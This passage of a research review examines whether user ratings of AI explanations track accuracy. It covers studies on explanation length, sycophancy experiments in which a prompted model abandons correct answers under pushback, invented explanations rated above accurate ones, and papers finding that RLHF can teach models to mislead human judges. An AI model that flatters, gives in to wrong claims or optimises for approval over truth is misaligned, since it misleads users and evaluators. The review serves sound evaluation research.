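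A smaller experiment with 27 students measured the effect of explanations on the same kind of puzzle. Each student answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer.

| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
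| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the reverse.

The purpose of the explanations may matter too. In the exam study, the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was told to defend whatever answer it received. ChatGPT-5 explained its own answers to the LSAT questions and might have mentioned a consideration that favoured another option. The LSAT students also had to choose an answer themselves, which may have made them compare the options more carefully than people who only had to say yes or no. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which mattered.

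General knowledge questions seem closer to the exam problems. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Giving sources made them rely less on the wrong answers, perhaps because laypeople can check a source.

### Length, difficulty and agreement

Ratings that favor good explanations only some of the time may also favor long ones. Smyth's team had 179 people estimate the probability that an AI's answers were correct. Some answers came with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with short ones (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the AI was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

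Long explanations didn't make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, people were more confident in the right one in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of certainty. Someone who couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%. The experiment used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and measured confidence in the answer rather than satisfaction with the explanation.

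A study of movie recommendations found that people also give longer explanations higher ratings. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, showed 216 people explanations that an AI had written using five different prompts. People rated their satisfaction, their understanding of why they saw the recommendation, and four other qualities. The correlation between length and ratings was 0.46. Explanations that were easier to read, according to a standard readability formula, got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.31.

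This looks like the opposite of the easiness effect and may resemble the scientificness effect, in which scientific style makes a text more credible. But the researchers did not vary length and difficulty separately. The shortest explanations, which averaged one sentence, also had the lowest ratings, perhaps because they said too little to seem helpful. Long sentences also lower the readability score, so people may have liked the extra detail and put up with the harder prose.

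The highest-rated explanations were also the least trustworthy. Participants gave an average of 3.63 out of 5 to explanations that an AI had made up without knowing the user's tastes or how the recommender worked. They gave 3.12 to the short explanations, which reported the actual connection the system had used, such as a shared genre. Participants were rating recommendations meant for somebody else, which made invented claims about that person's tastes harder to spot than claims about their own.

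Users may also reward an AI for agreeing with them. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions to make it more or less sycophantic. They then tested whether each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policies with one of the versions and rated it on a five-point scale.

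| Instructions to the model | Correct answers after pushback | Satisfaction, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree, even at the cost of accuracy | 8.7% | +0.52 |

All four versions scored 53 or 54% on general knowledge questions without pushback. The instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pushback but had little effect on its general knowledge.

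A company that chose by user satisfaction ratings would reject the version that best resisted pressure. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the other three, so the ratings wouldn't show that one of them had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers.

However, the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks. Raters discussed questions such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, where nobody could catch the AI in a factual error. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have preferred the warmer tone without objecting to accuracy. If so, a developer could fix the problem by making the accurate version friendlier.

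People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the model that had no special instructions. This result is borderline after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested. Losing a little confidence may be a sensible response to a good objection on a contested policy question, but people probably don't enjoy it.

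### Keeping the explanation with the highest rating

Suppose a company tests eight styles of explanation and keeps the one that users rate highest. If ratings and quality both follow a bell curve across styles, and correlate at r, the expected gain in quality over picking a style at random is:

expected gain = r × (average height of the top rating among the candidates)

with both measured in standard deviations. The highest of eight ratings is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.42r. It shrinks by a factor of r because a style can owe its high rating to quality or to anything else that users like, such as length.

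The table shows the expected gains if r is 0.24, and if the company could select by quality itself.

| Number of styles tested | Gain when choosing by ratings | Gain when choosing by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 |

Choosing by ratings is still better than choosing at random, but with eight styles, there is about a 36% chance that the top-rated one is below average in quality. Testing more styles doesn't help much, since the top-rated of 100 is on average less than half as good a choice as the truly best of eight.

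The value of r here is only illustrative. I took it from the upper end of the average correlations that Baer and colleagues found between people's satisfaction and their ability to predict an AI's output. Those correlations compare different people, but the company needs to know whether explanation styles with higher average ratings are better. The correlation across styles could be much higher, because averaging over many users removes a lot of noise, or it could be negative. Across the four kinds of explanation in the exam study, the correlation between helpfulness and correct judgments was −0.38. Across the three kinds of support in the LSAT study, the correlation between felt understanding and correct answers was 0.98. With so few points, we can't infer much from either correlation about the next set of explanations.

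Choosing by ratings also selects for other traits that correlate with ratings. If length correlated with ratings at 0.46, as in the movie study, the top-rated of eight styles would be about 0.65 standard deviations longer than average. The company would have increased length almost twice as much as quality, and might conclude that good explanations have to be long.

### Training on approval

Developers also use people's judgments to train AI systems, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The calculation above is a poor guide to this process because it assumes a fixed set of candidates, while training produces new responses. If there is a way to get approval without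 being right, the model may learn it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an early test that compared a model before and after RLHF. The researchers used programming problems and questions about long texts, for which they could determine the correct answers automatically. People recruited from universities and a freelancing site judged whether the model's outputs were correct. If training made the model more convincing, and not just better at the tasks, approval should rise more than correctness, and people should accept more wrong answers.

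The researchers report that RLHF had the second effect on both tasks. They measured how often people accepted wrong answers using only problems that the model had got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the trained model's remaining errors might have come from harder problems, on which anyone would be easier to fool. The result is now historical, because developers have since changed both their models and their training methods. The test is still a good one because it directly measures the rejection rate before and after a system has learned from people's approval.

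*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among those that receive high rewards. Suppose a user asks why vitamin C cures colds, and 30 of a model's 100 possible responses go along with the false premise. If 10 of the 20 responses with the highest rewards also go along with it, training will make the model agree more often, because 50% is more than 30%. If only 4 of the 20 do, training will make it agree less often. Whether learning from approval produces sycophancy therefore depends on what people prefer and on whether the reward model has learned their preferences correctly.

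Some evidence suggests that human preferences favor sycophantic answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 11 models, which protected users' self-image much more than humans did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took. The study also found that datasets of human preferences reward this behavior.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the view that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy by measuring it at different points in training. Models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes flattery, before anyone rates their responses.

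*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, notes that OpenAI released and then withdrew updates that made its models too flattering. It cites this as a sign that optimizing for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests. The withdrawals alone don't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

### What to measure besides ratings

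The most direct supplement is a test like the ones in the exam and LSAT studies, where people judge a mix of right and wrong answers. Researchers would need about 100 people for each explanation to reliably detect a 10-point difference in rejection rates, assuming each person judges four wrong answers and those judgments are independent. At the $5 maximum that Palod and colleagues paid each participant, testing eight explanations would cost about $4,000, plus the recruitment site's fees.

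Finding the questions is harder because researchers have to establish the right answers, which in medicine means paying specialists, and collect actual errors from the AI. The test should also resemble ordinary use, but if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a participant would have to see 80 answers to encounter four errors on average. If researchers raise the share of errors to save time, participants may become more suspicious than they normally would be.

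Participants in such a test can also estimate the probability that each answer is right, as participants did in the experiments by Smyth's team. This takes a few seconds and shows whether an explanation makes people too confident and whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The estimates in those experiments showed that the explanations did not convey all the useful information the models had. People who read the default explanations were more confident in the right answer in 59 or 60% of pairs, while the models' internal probabilities favored it in about 75 to 78%.

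The team then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates were more accurate in these cases, but they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which of the others is right.

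A company doesn't need to recruit participants to test whether a model gives in to pushback. Naveed and Fain's automatic test distinguished between versions of a model that users found equally satisfying. But it works only for questions with known answers, and it can't show whether users would notice when the model gives in.

Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts in an explanation because this would catch problems that ratings miss. For movie recommendations, a simple program could check whether the user had watched the films mentioned in the explanation. A pharmacist would need to check an explanation about drug interactions, and even a correct explanation can leave out what matters most to the patient.

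Having another AI judge the explanations would be much cheaper, but it may favor the same ones people do. In the movie study, AI judges, like people, gave higher ratings to longer and harder explanations, and rated invented reasons above the short, accurate ones. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had an AI rate explanations of other systems' predictions more than 17,000 times. Its ratings correlated with those of human participants at 0.69, so it could help a company predict what users will like.

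The AI rater was much worse at detecting whether an explanation was true of the system. The researchers checked some of the explanations by removing the inputs listed as important and measuring how much the system's output changed. If an explanation is right, the output should change a lot. The AI's ratings of faithfulness had a correlation of only −0.13 with the results of this check. They were more closely related to whether an explanation stayed the same when the inputs changed slightly, but an explanation can be consistently wrong.

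Finally, a company could ask users some weeks later whether the answer turned out to be right. This would cover the questions people actually ask, including those without an answer key. But many users would not reply, and others would never have found out. A patient who took bad advice about grapefruit and felt fine might wrongly report that the chatbot had been right.
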